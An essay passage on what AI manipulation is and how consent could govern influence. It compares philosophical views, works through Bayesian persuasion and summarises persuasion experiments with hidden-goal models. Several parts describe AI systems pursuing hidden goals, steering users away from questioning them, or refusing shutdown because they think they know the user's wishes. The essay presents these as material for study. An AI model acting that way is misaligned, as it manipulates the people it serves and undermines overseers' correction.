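One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as their reputation suggests. Taken literally, this definition misses most of what people call manipulation, since someone who gives in to nagging has usually thought about it a lot. If the definition instead covers all non-rational influence, it includes too much. It would count both graphic pictures of what smoking does and the question "how would you feel if someone did that to you?" as manipulation, because both can move people who already know the facts.

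*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) argues that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three writers, adds that online manipulation exploits weak points in how people decide. The hidden-influence account fits a shop that secretly reorders its listings for each customer, but it fits nagging badly, because nagging is hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim.

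The philosopher Michael Klenk has a moral objection as well to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, exposing manipulation ends it, which encourages regulators to train the public to spot tricks when they could be stopping the people who use them. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) also recalls the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still feel at home.

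A third view treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to get someone into a faulty mental state, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention that dwells on something less important to the choice. On this view, the adviser in the earlier example who gave accurate figures but dwelt on one patient's regret counts as manipulative.

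Defenders of the trickery view disagree about whether to judge what is faulty by the manipulator's own standards or by the truth. A system that argues for a false medical claim it sincerely believes isn't manipulating anyone if its own standards apply, but it might be if the standard is the truth. Either way the view relies on an intention to mislead, but Klenk points to software that tests many versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most, which may be full of tricks that nobody intended.

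Other philosophers emphasise pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Most writers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation works this way. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both induce a mistake. On this account, manipulative pressure works when and because people act *akratically*, meaning against their own better judgement. This fits someone who gives in to nagging while still thinking they should refuse, but it is less convincing for the doctor's patient, who may sensibly decide that keeping the doctor's goodwill is worth taking a mild drug.

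Klenk's own view is that influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the influencer's choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference, and compares it to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech that is indifferent to the truth. The manipulator may plan carefully, and is careless only about whether the target ends up with better reasons. The view can also cover machines without assuming they have intentions, because one can ask what a feature is for. For example, if a recommender plays the next video to keep people watching, that feature's function isn't to give them reasons to watch.

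### The five views on five cases

Suppose the treatment adviser wants a hesitant patient to accept treatment A. It might do any of these things:

- *Guilt trip:* it says that the patient is letting their children down by hesitating, although waiting a week would do no harm.
- *Apt fear:* the patient is ignoring a dangerous infection, and it describes vividly what untreated infections do.
- *Charm:* it is so warm and funny that the patient agrees in order to please it.
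- *Testimony:* it says "A is right for you", and the patient takes its word.
- *Open flattery:* it announces that flattered people agree more often, and then flatters the patient.

The views classify these as manipulation or not as follows:

| | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apt fear | Yes, on a broad reading | No | No | No | Depends on the motive |
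| Charm | Disputed | Sometimes | Usually not | Slightly | Depends on the motive |
| Testimony | Yes, on a broad reading | No | No, if sincere | No | No, if sincere |
| Open flattery | Yes, on a broad reading | No | Only if the patient believes it | No | Yes |

The guilt trip is the case most people would call manipulation, but the hidden-influence view doesn't count it as such. Klenk thinks it bypasses rational deliberation because it targets emotions, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the person being guilt-tripped can still deliberate. The trickery view does count it as manipulation, because the guilt is undeserved. If the patient had promised their children to start treatment that day, the same sentence might be a fair reminder. Klenk makes this point with "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and doubts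 that software could tell the two apart by wording alone.

The trickery view gives the most natural answer about apt fear, because the infection really is frightening and so the fear isn't faulty. On the carelessness view, the answer depends on why the adviser chose its description. The adviser is manipulating the patient if it chose the words because they scored best in trials, but not if it chose the same words to help the patient grasp the danger. The motive matters because it is a guide to what the adviser will do next. An adviser that follows its trial scores will frighten patients with minor infections too, if that also scores well.

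Views of manipulation disagree about charm, and perhaps they should. Neither Klenk nor the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy easily explains what is faulty or bypassed when somebody agrees to please a charming person. Most people would want an AI adviser to be pleasant, and would mind only if it became more charming whenever a patient was about to refuse.

Testimony matters most for how useful AI systems can be, because people mostly consult advisers about things they can't check themselves. Klenk argues that accepting someone's word on trust bypasses conscious deliberation but is hardly ever manipulation. The rational persuasion account can allow testimony if "evidence the person can assess" includes evidence about the source. Patients have good reason to heed an adviser that is right 90% of the time, even if it only names a treatment, provided they have some way to know its record, which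 they may not have for a new system.

A cautious developer might ban everything that any of the views counts as manipulation. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues took roughly this approach when they defined manipulation for language systems, combining bypassed reason, trickery and pressure because they considered a wider definition safer. They acknowledged that theirs might be too wide. For the adviser, a ban on every case with a "yes" in its row would rule out testimony and apt warnings, which make up most of the job. A ban on only what all five views count as manipulation would cover none of the five cases.

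The carelessness view handles these cases best, but it is unclear what counts as revealing reasons. Klenk accepts that on some readings every generative AI system would be manipulative, which would make the label useless. One suggestion is to compare a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and to treat a difference as a warning sign.

The view also gives a developer a reason to choose rewards carefully. A tutor trained only on test scores chooses its methods because they raise scores, whether or not the child understands anything. A test of whether the child can spot a wrong answer, like the one suggested earlier, would limit the harm this indifference could do.

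Sometimes there is no neutral way to present a fact. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate, and an adviser that gives both figures still has to give one first. That doesn't entitle the adviser to choose whichever order sells the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers and uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. An adviser could avoid exploiting the order by choosing it at random.

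Even with an agreed definition of manipulation, a ban would sometimes prevent manipulation that does good. Suppose someone has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend could stop them only with a guilt trip. Many philosophers would say the guilt trip is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. An AI system under a strict ban couldn't weigh those reasons against each other. This would make it less helpful, though perhaps only modestly, since the example supposes that honest encouragement has already failed.

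### Honest evidence that doesn't help the listener

Only the carelessness view handles a case from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time and chooses what investigation to run. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

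Without an investigation the judge acquits everybody and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three innocent defendants in seven. For 100 defendants:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Result clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant has a 30/60 chance of being guilty, so the judge has no preference. By assumption, the judge then convicts. Convictions rise from 0 to 60, but the judge is still right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 whom the result cleared. A thorough investigation would have produced 30 convictions and no mistakes.

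The result hardly depends on the tie. If the investigation pointed to 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, the judge would slightly prefer to convict, would convict 59 people, and would be right 71 times.

The same arithmetic applies to the treatment adviser, because B suited 30% of the patients in the earlier example. An honest adviser recommended B to 34 of every 100 patients, and 90 of the 100 got the right treatment. A seller of B who could choose which test to run would get 60 to take B, but only 70 of the 100 would get the right treatment, the same number as without the test. The seller would change more decisions than the adviser without helping patients on average.

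A stricter listener is harder to exploit but gains no more. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would need to be 90% sure of guilt to convict. The prosecutor's best investigation would then lead to the conviction of the 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 innocent ones. This protects most of the innocent, but by the judge's own standards the 3.3 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals they replace. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, under mild assumptions, that when a listener choosing among a limited set of actions remains uncertain, the persuader's best evidence generally leaves the listener indifferent between two of those actions.

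The prosecutor passes almost every test so far. The judge assesses real evidence, knows about the prosecutor's motive, and feels no pressure. The prosecutor doesn't trick the judge either, because a defendant whose result points to guilt really is 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor also stays within Kanwal and Tran's limit on error, since the judge's average error, measured by the Brier score, falls from 0.21 to 0.15. The judge knows more than before, but not enough to make better decisions.

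The carelessness view flags the prosecutor, who chose the investigation for the number of convictions it would produce rather than for what it would reveal. A test based on the value of information also flags the case, because that value is zero. But a developer who only required the value to be above zero would accept the version in which the judge is right 71 times out of 100. A better test would compare people's decisions with those they would have made on the best evidence the system could have gathered. By that standard, both versions fall short, because the judge is right only 70 or 71 times when 100 was possible.

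Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader controls what evidence exists and can't hide a result. They show that no other form of communication in their setting would benefit the persuader more. A judge who could order a second investigation would be harder to steer, and so would a patient who could consult someone else. An AI adviser that decides which studies to look up has much of the prosecutor's power, especially over people who consult nothing else.

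### What experiments on persuasion have found

Akbulut and colleagues measured how a system tries to influence people separately from whether it succeeds. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as moving them toward the riskier of two funds. For one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and for the other, it had instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The rest of the participants read cards that presented only one side.

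The researchers distinguish *process harm*, an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from *outcome harm*, a bad effect on what the person believes or does. To estimate process harm, they had a language model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. For outcome harm, they recorded whether people moved toward the hidden goal and whether they would act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

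On public policy, both versions of the model generally moved more people than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The manipulative instructions did, however, strengthen more people's existing views about the investments and reverse more people's preferences about the supplements. Forbidding these tactics would thus have only slightly reduced the model's power to persuade people about policy. This suggests that an adviser can be effective without them, but also that banning them would do little to limit political persuasion.

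People tended to change their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other groups. The correlations are weak, and the researchers describe them as exploratory. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting persuasion, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

The outcome figures count anyone who moved toward the hidden goal, including people who heard a good argument for it, which is why the paper uses the term "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy". DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), is less clear about this distinction. It defines beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. A guilt trip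 that gets a patient to take the right treatment fits neither definition, though the paper would count it as a process harm.

Software that looks for manipulative language can likewise find tactics without showing whether they changed anyone's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conversations, the model pursued a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. The researchers scored the conversations with methods from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but were typically wrong by about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

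Shen and colleagues don't conclude that the detectors are useless, since spotting a deceptive sentence is worth doing even if nobody believes it. But a regulator's choice of measurement largely determines which systems fail. A test based on language would fail a system that uses clumsy guilt-trips and persuades nobody, and it could pass one that gives smooth advice and changes people's beliefs a lot.

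The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that facts are not simply safer than emotional tactics, which makes the rational persuasion account less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.34 percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation. Models told to give facts and evidence shifted views by 10.60 points, more than with any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Information about the individual user added less than half a point.

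The effect lasted, at least in part. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

Strategies that included more facts were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra checkable claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when its instructions stressed information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so 25 claims would be about one every 22 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to assess the evidence. The replies take the form of rational persuasion, but a reader who is impressed by the number of facts isn't responding to the evidence itself.

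Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that when training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. One training method used a second model to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, then picked the reply with the highest prediction. It made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. An incentive ban would forbid this kind of reward, and I think that would have been good in this case.

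Each model argued for an assigned position, so even if it had made only accurate claims, it could have chosen facts that helped its side and left out the rest, much as the prosecutor chose an investigation. An honest adviser would also have to include the facts that count against its recommendation.

The same abilities can do people good. In the experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues described earlier, conversations with an AI system durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. A strict effect ban would forbid those conversations. The rational persuasion account would allow them if the evidence was sound and people had a real chance to answer back, as they do in a conversation. Forbidding such conversations would lose a large benefit, since many people have spent years failing to argue a relative out of a conspiracy theory.

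But giving reasons may work just as well for persuading people of falsehoods. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others whose title says that language models "can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies". They also cite a paper by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, which reports that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Requiring a system to give reasons is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check those reasons, and the listener often can't do that well.

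### Whether manipulation is more than influence people dislike

Steven Byrnes doubts that any of these definitions will hold up. He suggests in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people call an action manipulated when they trace it back to someone else's free will. If a person presses a button after being lied to about what it does, the press seems to be the liar's doing. But this way of thinking assumes that free choices have no earlier causes, and every choice has causes such as upbringing and hunger. Byrnes argues that the better an AI could predict people, the less sense it would make for the AI to separate people's own choices from choices that something else produced.

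Byrnes also thinks the label depends largely on approval, since people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. Those who become skilled at changing what others want usually describe it as inspiration or leadership, and he notes that the famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, with "influence" rather than "manipulate" in the title. He worries that an AI with a strong goal of its own would do the same. It could sincerely want not to manipulate anyone, yet gradually steer a whole society toward its goal while thinking of every step as helpful advice.

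If approval is the test, a developer could train a system on people's judgements of which conversations are good. People would have to make those judgements before being influenced, since a brainwashed person approves of the result. Byrnes thinks even this may fail, because the system could slowly change the judgements it learns from. Klenk likewise imagines an AI that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate, and concludes that the definition of manipulation can't depend entirely on what people think manipulation is.

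Byrnes discusses a way to distinguish counsel from manipulation that doesn't depend on free will or present approval. Counsel would move people toward what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulation would move them away from it. He thinks this distinction is worth considering but doesn't know how to train the kind of AI he studies to care about it. It is also unclear what unlimited reflection would lead to, or whether a person could go through it and stay sane.

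Some philosophers share the doubt about definitions but are less pessimistic. In 2025 Shlomo Cohen argued that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, and that no single feature is present in every case. On his view manipulation has no sharp boundary, and much of it is harmless, such as easing a shy person's nerves at a party. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that a government should regulate. An approximate definition works better for a law about present-day products than for Byrnes's problem, because a court can extend the rule when a company finds a gap in it, but a very capable AI system might use the gap before anybody noticed.

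A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that a precise notion of manipulation exists. A general intelligence probably solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one problem could rewrite the other parts' goals whenever that helped, the whole would never finish anything complicated. So any working mind must have some way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that someone drying a sweater before a party simply keeps the party in mind. The reader admitted that the argument leaves the notion undefined.

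Deception, at least, seems definable without any view about free will. Suppose that a system deceives someone about a claim if its own information counts against the claim, it acts in a way that makes the person more inclined to believe the claim, and it acts that way because of this effect. The liar with the button meets all three conditions even if physics settled everybody's behaviour long ago. Researchers can also try to test each condition. Shkolnikov's experiment with the trader roughly tested the third by varying whether the manager could still be misled.

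The results there changed with the wording of the question, so the definition is easier to state than to apply. It also covers only part of what worries people, since neither the open flatterer nor the prosecutor is deceiving anybody. But a ban on deception would restrict the three example systems very little. The bridge app would have to change only if it had been telling both drivers that the other would wait, and the tutor would only have to stop pretending not to know the answer.

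## Consent to being influenced

Under a ban on deception, an adviser could still flatter its patient openly, and the patient might object that nobody had asked whether they wanted this. Under the *consent account*, that objection is decisive, because influence is acceptable only when the person agrees to it or would agree under stated conditions.

A rule that allows influence only with consent gives up very little helpfulness in principle, because people can agree to almost anything. A smoker can ask for frightening pictures of diseased lungs, and someone afraid of flying can ask a chatbot to talk them onto the plane. A strict ban on any effect on beliefs forbids both. A reader of *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argued that once people consent to manipulation, it becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching.

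*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists three conditions for consent involving personal data: the person must be informed, must choose freely and must be capable of deciding. These conditions can also be hard to meet when the aim is to influence beliefs. A child learning fractions is too young to meet the last one, so a parent or school has to agree on the child's behalf. Being informed is difficult at any age, because someone who already knew exactly what a lesson would teach them would have little need for it.

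### When the person has to agree

The simplest version requires consent before the influence starts. Therapy is the strongest example, since the client wants to change and has chosen someone to help. But as another reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out, some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated, even outside cults. When they agreed, they were predicting, from what they knew of the therapist, that they would be glad of the changes, not approving in advance whatever the therapist might do.

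A client can end the sessions, but can't go back to seeing things as they did before, and may no longer want to. Similarly, Pistilli and Trevelin describe how people can withdraw permission to use their data, while a model already trained on the data keeps what it learned.

People can consent in advance to being influenced at times when they expect to be weak or confused. A smoker who is trying to quit can tell an assistant in January to nag them in February, however much they complain. People can sometimes work out which kinds of manipulation they would later be grateful for and agree to those beforehand. But by February the smoker may have learned something they didn't know in January.

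Requiring approval afterwards suits education, since many adults are glad they were made to learn fractions even though they would have refused at the time. But brainwashing also makes people glad of what was done to them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob. If Bob as he is at the end determines the score, a system needs only one showing, instead of three, to score higher by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. That one showing scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

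Judging a change beforehand avoids this. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. A reader of Byrnes's essay connected this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, on which people should normally defer to the opinions they expect to hold later, except in cases such as being drunk or having been gaslit. The reader calls a change of mind *legitimate* when the person can defer in advance to the resulting opinion, but expects that specifying exactly which changes qualify will be as complicated as human values.

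In the last version, consent depends on what the person would agree to after ideal reflection, with enough time and information. This can justify help that people turn down out of fear or ignorance. A patient who won't look at survival figures might, on reflection, want an adviser to bring them up gently.

However, ideal reflection may have no single result. Someone who read the case for animal rights before the case against might become a vegetarian, but might not if they read them in the opposite order. Byrnes also asks how many people would reach true beliefs even in ideal conditions, and whether an AI that served the ideal self would still accept correction from the actual one. If the patient told the adviser to stop, the adviser might decide that the patient's ideal self would want it to continue. So this version is a poor safeguard against an AI that is wrong about people.

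### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of "consent now" in reply to *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018). Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding which grandnephews to favour in his will. There are too many albums to look through, so the valet can sway the decision by choosing which photos go on top. An honest valet could pick a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base the decision on.

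Suppose the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness. The valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after some coaxing, but it is unclear whether a loyal valet should coax him. Suppose he then asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity. His ideas are so vague that almost any lesson would fit them, so the valet could get him to care about animals, health or low administrative costs. Armstrong concludes that forbidding lies and threats is useless if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation.

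Christiano answered that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. If asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, so the AI shouldn't try to change his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse. He can check by asking it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it is trying to get him to believe something, he can tell it that it has misunderstood what he wants, and it should stop.

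The AI might lie, but the user could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught, the AI would have to tell many consistent lies, which is a much more blatant failure than slightly biasing how it presents things. Christiano hoped this would separate AIs that respect the user's wishes from AIs that work against them, with few unclear cases in between.

The rule barely reduces how helpful the three example systems can be. The tutor can say it is trying to get the child to see why 1/2 + 1/3 can't be 2/5, and the adviser can say it favours treatment B and wants to explain why.

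Armstrong replied that true answers can mislead. The valet could truthfully say that he is helping the billionaire write his will as well as he can. Another reader imagined an AI that is sincere but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It offers to go through the case for and against some value, the user accepts, and the AI answers every question honestly, but the user still ends up with the wrong view. Christiano accepted this because people can also get moral questions wrong by themselves. That seems right as a defence of consent, which protects a person's control over how they change but doesn't guarantee that they will change for the better.

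A harder problem is that the person giving consent keeps changing. Christiano meant the consent of the current user, so each time the AI changes the user's mind, the next request for consent goes to a slightly different person, and small errors could add up. If users have only a vague idea of how they want to develop, they also leave most of the choice to the AI's default behavior. Christiano thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had changed people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. That comparison is a guess, but people already don't consent to most of what shapes them.

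An AI can also influence which questions people ask. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, two readers considered an AI that follows instructions but would also like a future full of pink ponies. Its user has told it to report anything the user might consider manipulative. One reader expected the AI to admit that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies look good, and the user could then tell it to stop. The other thought the AI might guide the conversation so that the user never asked, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask instead. It might also choose plans that would sound harmless when described honestly.

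The first reader replied that an AI wouldn't do this if it cared more about following instructions than about ponies. But then the test depends on the AI already having roughly the right priorities. A developer could reduce that dependence by having someone else ask the question at random times, so that the AI couldn't prevent it, though this wouldn't help with plans chosen to sound harmless.

### When people disagree with their earlier selves

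Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Her case shows how much the versions of consent can differ.

| Whose agreement counts | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Alice now | Order the food |
| Alice when she made the rule | Refuse |
| Alice afterwards | Whatever leaves her most satisfied, which may include soothing her worries about her health |
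| Alice after ideal reflection | Guess what she would conclude |

Carroll and colleagues use the case to show that the right answer may be unclear. Always favoring a person's earlier preferences can also be dangerous. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when a developer recorded his preferences, a system that followed those preferences would convert him again whenever he stopped believing.

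Alice may have changed her mind because she is hungry, because her doctor told her that the diet is no longer necessary, or because the assistant talked her out of worrying. When she makes the rule, she could add that any request to drop it takes effect the next day. The delay would get her through most cravings, and if her doctor had ended the diet, she would miss only one takeaway. It wouldn't protect her from the assistant, because if it had talked her out of worrying, she would still want the fast food the next day. To protect her from the assistant, the developer would have to make sure that it gained nothing from her dropping the rule. This is an incentive ban limited to a single decision, so the assistant could still work hard to make vegetables sound appealing.

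Max Harms, whose formula penalised an AI for changing people's values, described a case in which the earlier self gives no instruction. On Monday, Harms wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange anyone's neurons to bring that about. An AI that simply served his Monday wishes might do it anyway. Harms thinks the AI should follow his Monday instructions and leave his Tuesday wishes alone, even if his distrust is unfounded.

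A reader replied that someone in this position both wants and doesn't want the change, so the AI should ask when and how they would like it to influence them. Harms worried about treating what people say as just one more clue to what they want. An AI that did so might take a diary entry as permission, or refuse to shut down when told to because it was confident it knew its owner's real wishes better.

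This is a good reason to require people to give consent, instead of letting an AI infer it. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that European data protection law similarly requires "a clear affirmative act". The drawback is that Harms may stay on the sofa on Tuesday and regret it. But Harms could avoid that with one sentence on Monday, such as "remind me at six and don't let me say I'm tired".

### What an instruction permits

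People rarely say how much they want an AI to influence them. The budget of influence that a reader suggested to Harms doesn't require them to, because it treats ordinary requests as consent to ordinary effects. Someone who says "teach me philosophy" expects to change their mind about a few things, and would be surprised if an AI either prevented that or used the lesson to recruit them to a cause.

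To apply the idea, the AI would consider various ways of carrying out the request and prefer a typical one. Suppose philosophy courses usually shift a student's confidence in free will up or down by 5 to 15 points out of 100. A course that shifted it by 40 points would be suspicious, and so would a course designed to shift nobody's confidence, which an effect ban would require.

A limit on the amount of influence wouldn't stop Harms's propagandist, who could pay for lessons that each shift students by only 10 points. So the reader added that the kind of influence should be unsurprising too. A lesson that a propagandist has paid for fails that test however little it changes. If the AI is unsure, it should ask, as it would about any other part of the task. The reader didn't think the AI should always turn sponsors away without asking, because somebody might be glad to hear that their insurer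 will pay them to give up smoking.

This form of the consent account seems the most practical because it needs no extra questions in ordinary cases. It also lets the scope of consent vary with the subject. A user who says "Teach me fractions" consents to having their beliefs about fractions completely changed, while one who says "help me choose a treatment" consents to a recommendation but probably not to a campaign of persuasion.

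A standard based on what counts as ordinary influence can drift. If each year's AI tutors influenced students 20% more than the last, and developers updated the standard to match, a normal lesson would have about twice the effect after four years. Developers could keep human teachers as the standard instead, but then an AI tutor might look suspicious just because it explained things better.

### Asking all the future selves

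*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) sketches a way to use people's later approval without rewarding brainwashing. The report is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and the sketch assumes this problem has been solved, so people can at least get honest answers to questions they already understand.

This approach relies on people trusting their near-future selves. Someone can't judge what the world should look like in a century, but can judge whether they would rather be the version of themselves who got dinner tomorrow or the one who went hungry. The version they prefer then chooses among later versions, and so on. After many steps, the chain reaches someone wise enough to judge the distant results of what the AI does today. At any step, the person can also hand the choice to someone they trust more, including an AI.

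Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They find nothing wrong with how they reached this view, so a rule that requires only their approval afterwards would permit the advert. But they could have seen many other adverts, and beforehand they had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the future selves who saw a different advert think a world full of paperclips would be terrible. The AI can see that this one future self disagrees with the rest, so it doesn't need to detect the manipulation.

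A reader of Byrnes's essay, who had low confidence in the details, summarised the resulting rule. The AI takes an action only if the long-term future selves arising from all the actions it could take would, on the whole, approve. The reader illustrated it with an AI that can give someone experiences which make them care more about cats or more about dogs. Each experience has half the effect of the one before. If w₀ is how much more the person cares about cats to begin with, they end up at

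w = w₀ + s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …

where each s is +1 for a cat experience and −1 for a dog experience. An AI that likes cats can show three cat experiences first and move the person by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. But if every sequence is equally likely, the possible future selves are spread evenly between w₀ − 1 and w₀ + 1, and their average is still w₀. Judged by all of them together, the AI has little room to favour either animal.

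The answer is less clear if there is only one powerful experience, and it moves people by 1 toward cats. If half the future selves have it, the average moves by 0.5. If the experience is so elaborate that only a tenth of the AI's possible actions would produce it, the average moves by 0.1. Somebody has to choose how much weight each possible action gets, and that choice determines how much the person should care about cats.

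The report acknowledges other gaps. The AI must be able to say what would have happened if it, or some rival, had acted differently, and nobody knows whether it could. If several marketers are all selling paperclips, most future selves may have been persuaded by an advert. The majority can also be wrong without any manipulation. Suppose people could breathe many different mixtures of gases, but every mixture except ordinary air slowly drove them mad. Most future selves would then be mad, and their shared opinion would count as the correct one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests giving more weight to conditions similar to those people are used to. This seems sensible, but someone has to choose which conditions matter. The reader who summarised the proposal expected it to fail for extremely capable AI if people only ever deferred to other people, but hoped that people would have handed over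 to a trustworthy AI before then.

The main problem for helpfulness is that good arguments can be as rare as clever adverts, so the method can filter out both. Suppose a friend has a good argument for becoming a vegetarian, but only one in a hundred of your future selves would hear it. The other 99 still eat meat, so they outvote the one who was persuaded. Christiano confirmed in a discussion of the report that the method would filter out anything that significantly changed people's values unless they specifically wanted it. In practice, the sketch is close to an effect ban on values, with an average over many possible futures as the baseline. It allows the fractions tutor, because the future selves can all check the sum, but a philosophy tutor would have to rely on the student having asked for philosophy.

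### What asking costs

No study seems to have measured how much usefulness an AI system loses by asking for consent, but a rough calculation shows how the loss arises. Suppose an office assistant could make 40 suggestions a day, ten that would save four minutes each and thirty that would save five seconds each. If answering a request for permission takes ten seconds, the thirty small suggestions aren't worth asking about, and dropping them loses 150 seconds. Asking about the ten large ones takes another 100. The worker therefore loses 250 of the 2,550 seconds that the suggestions would have saved, or about a tenth. Asking for general permission once each morning would take only ten seconds, but the worker would know less about what they were agreeing to.

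Frequent requests also make consent less meaningful, because people stop reading them and agree to everything, as many do with cookie notices. The drivers at the narrow bridge couldn't safely read a request while driving, so their app has to get permission when they install it.

Some help stops working if the system announces it. An assistant can't ask its owner's permission to help plan a surprise party for them. A tutor that shows a child a wrong solution and asks whether it can be right learns little about what the child understands if it has already said the answer is wrong. A nurse who chats to a nervous patient to distract them from a needle shouldn't say when the needle is coming.

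General consent in advance recovers most of this help. The tutor can tell the child at the start of the school year that some of the worked solutions will contain mistakes, and the patient can ask the nurse to distract them without saying when. Consent cannot recover help that depends on the person never suspecting the influence, such as praise from an assistant whose owner has told it to be encouraging whatever the quality of the work. People might miss such help, but it is hard to distinguish from the flattery that made a ban attractive.

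### Warnings and wishes

A person can't consent to influence they don't know about, so any version of consent that requires actual agreement also requires some disclosure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how disclosure affects persuasion. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political subject and then talked to a language model instructed to change those views. Some had first read a short warning that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

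Without a warning, people's answers moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, though with a wide margin of error. Warnings cut the movement by about 48%. They may have reduced persuasion by more than that, because some extreme answers would probably have drifted back toward the middle anyway, and the model nearly always argued against people's starting position, so this drift would have looked like persuasion.

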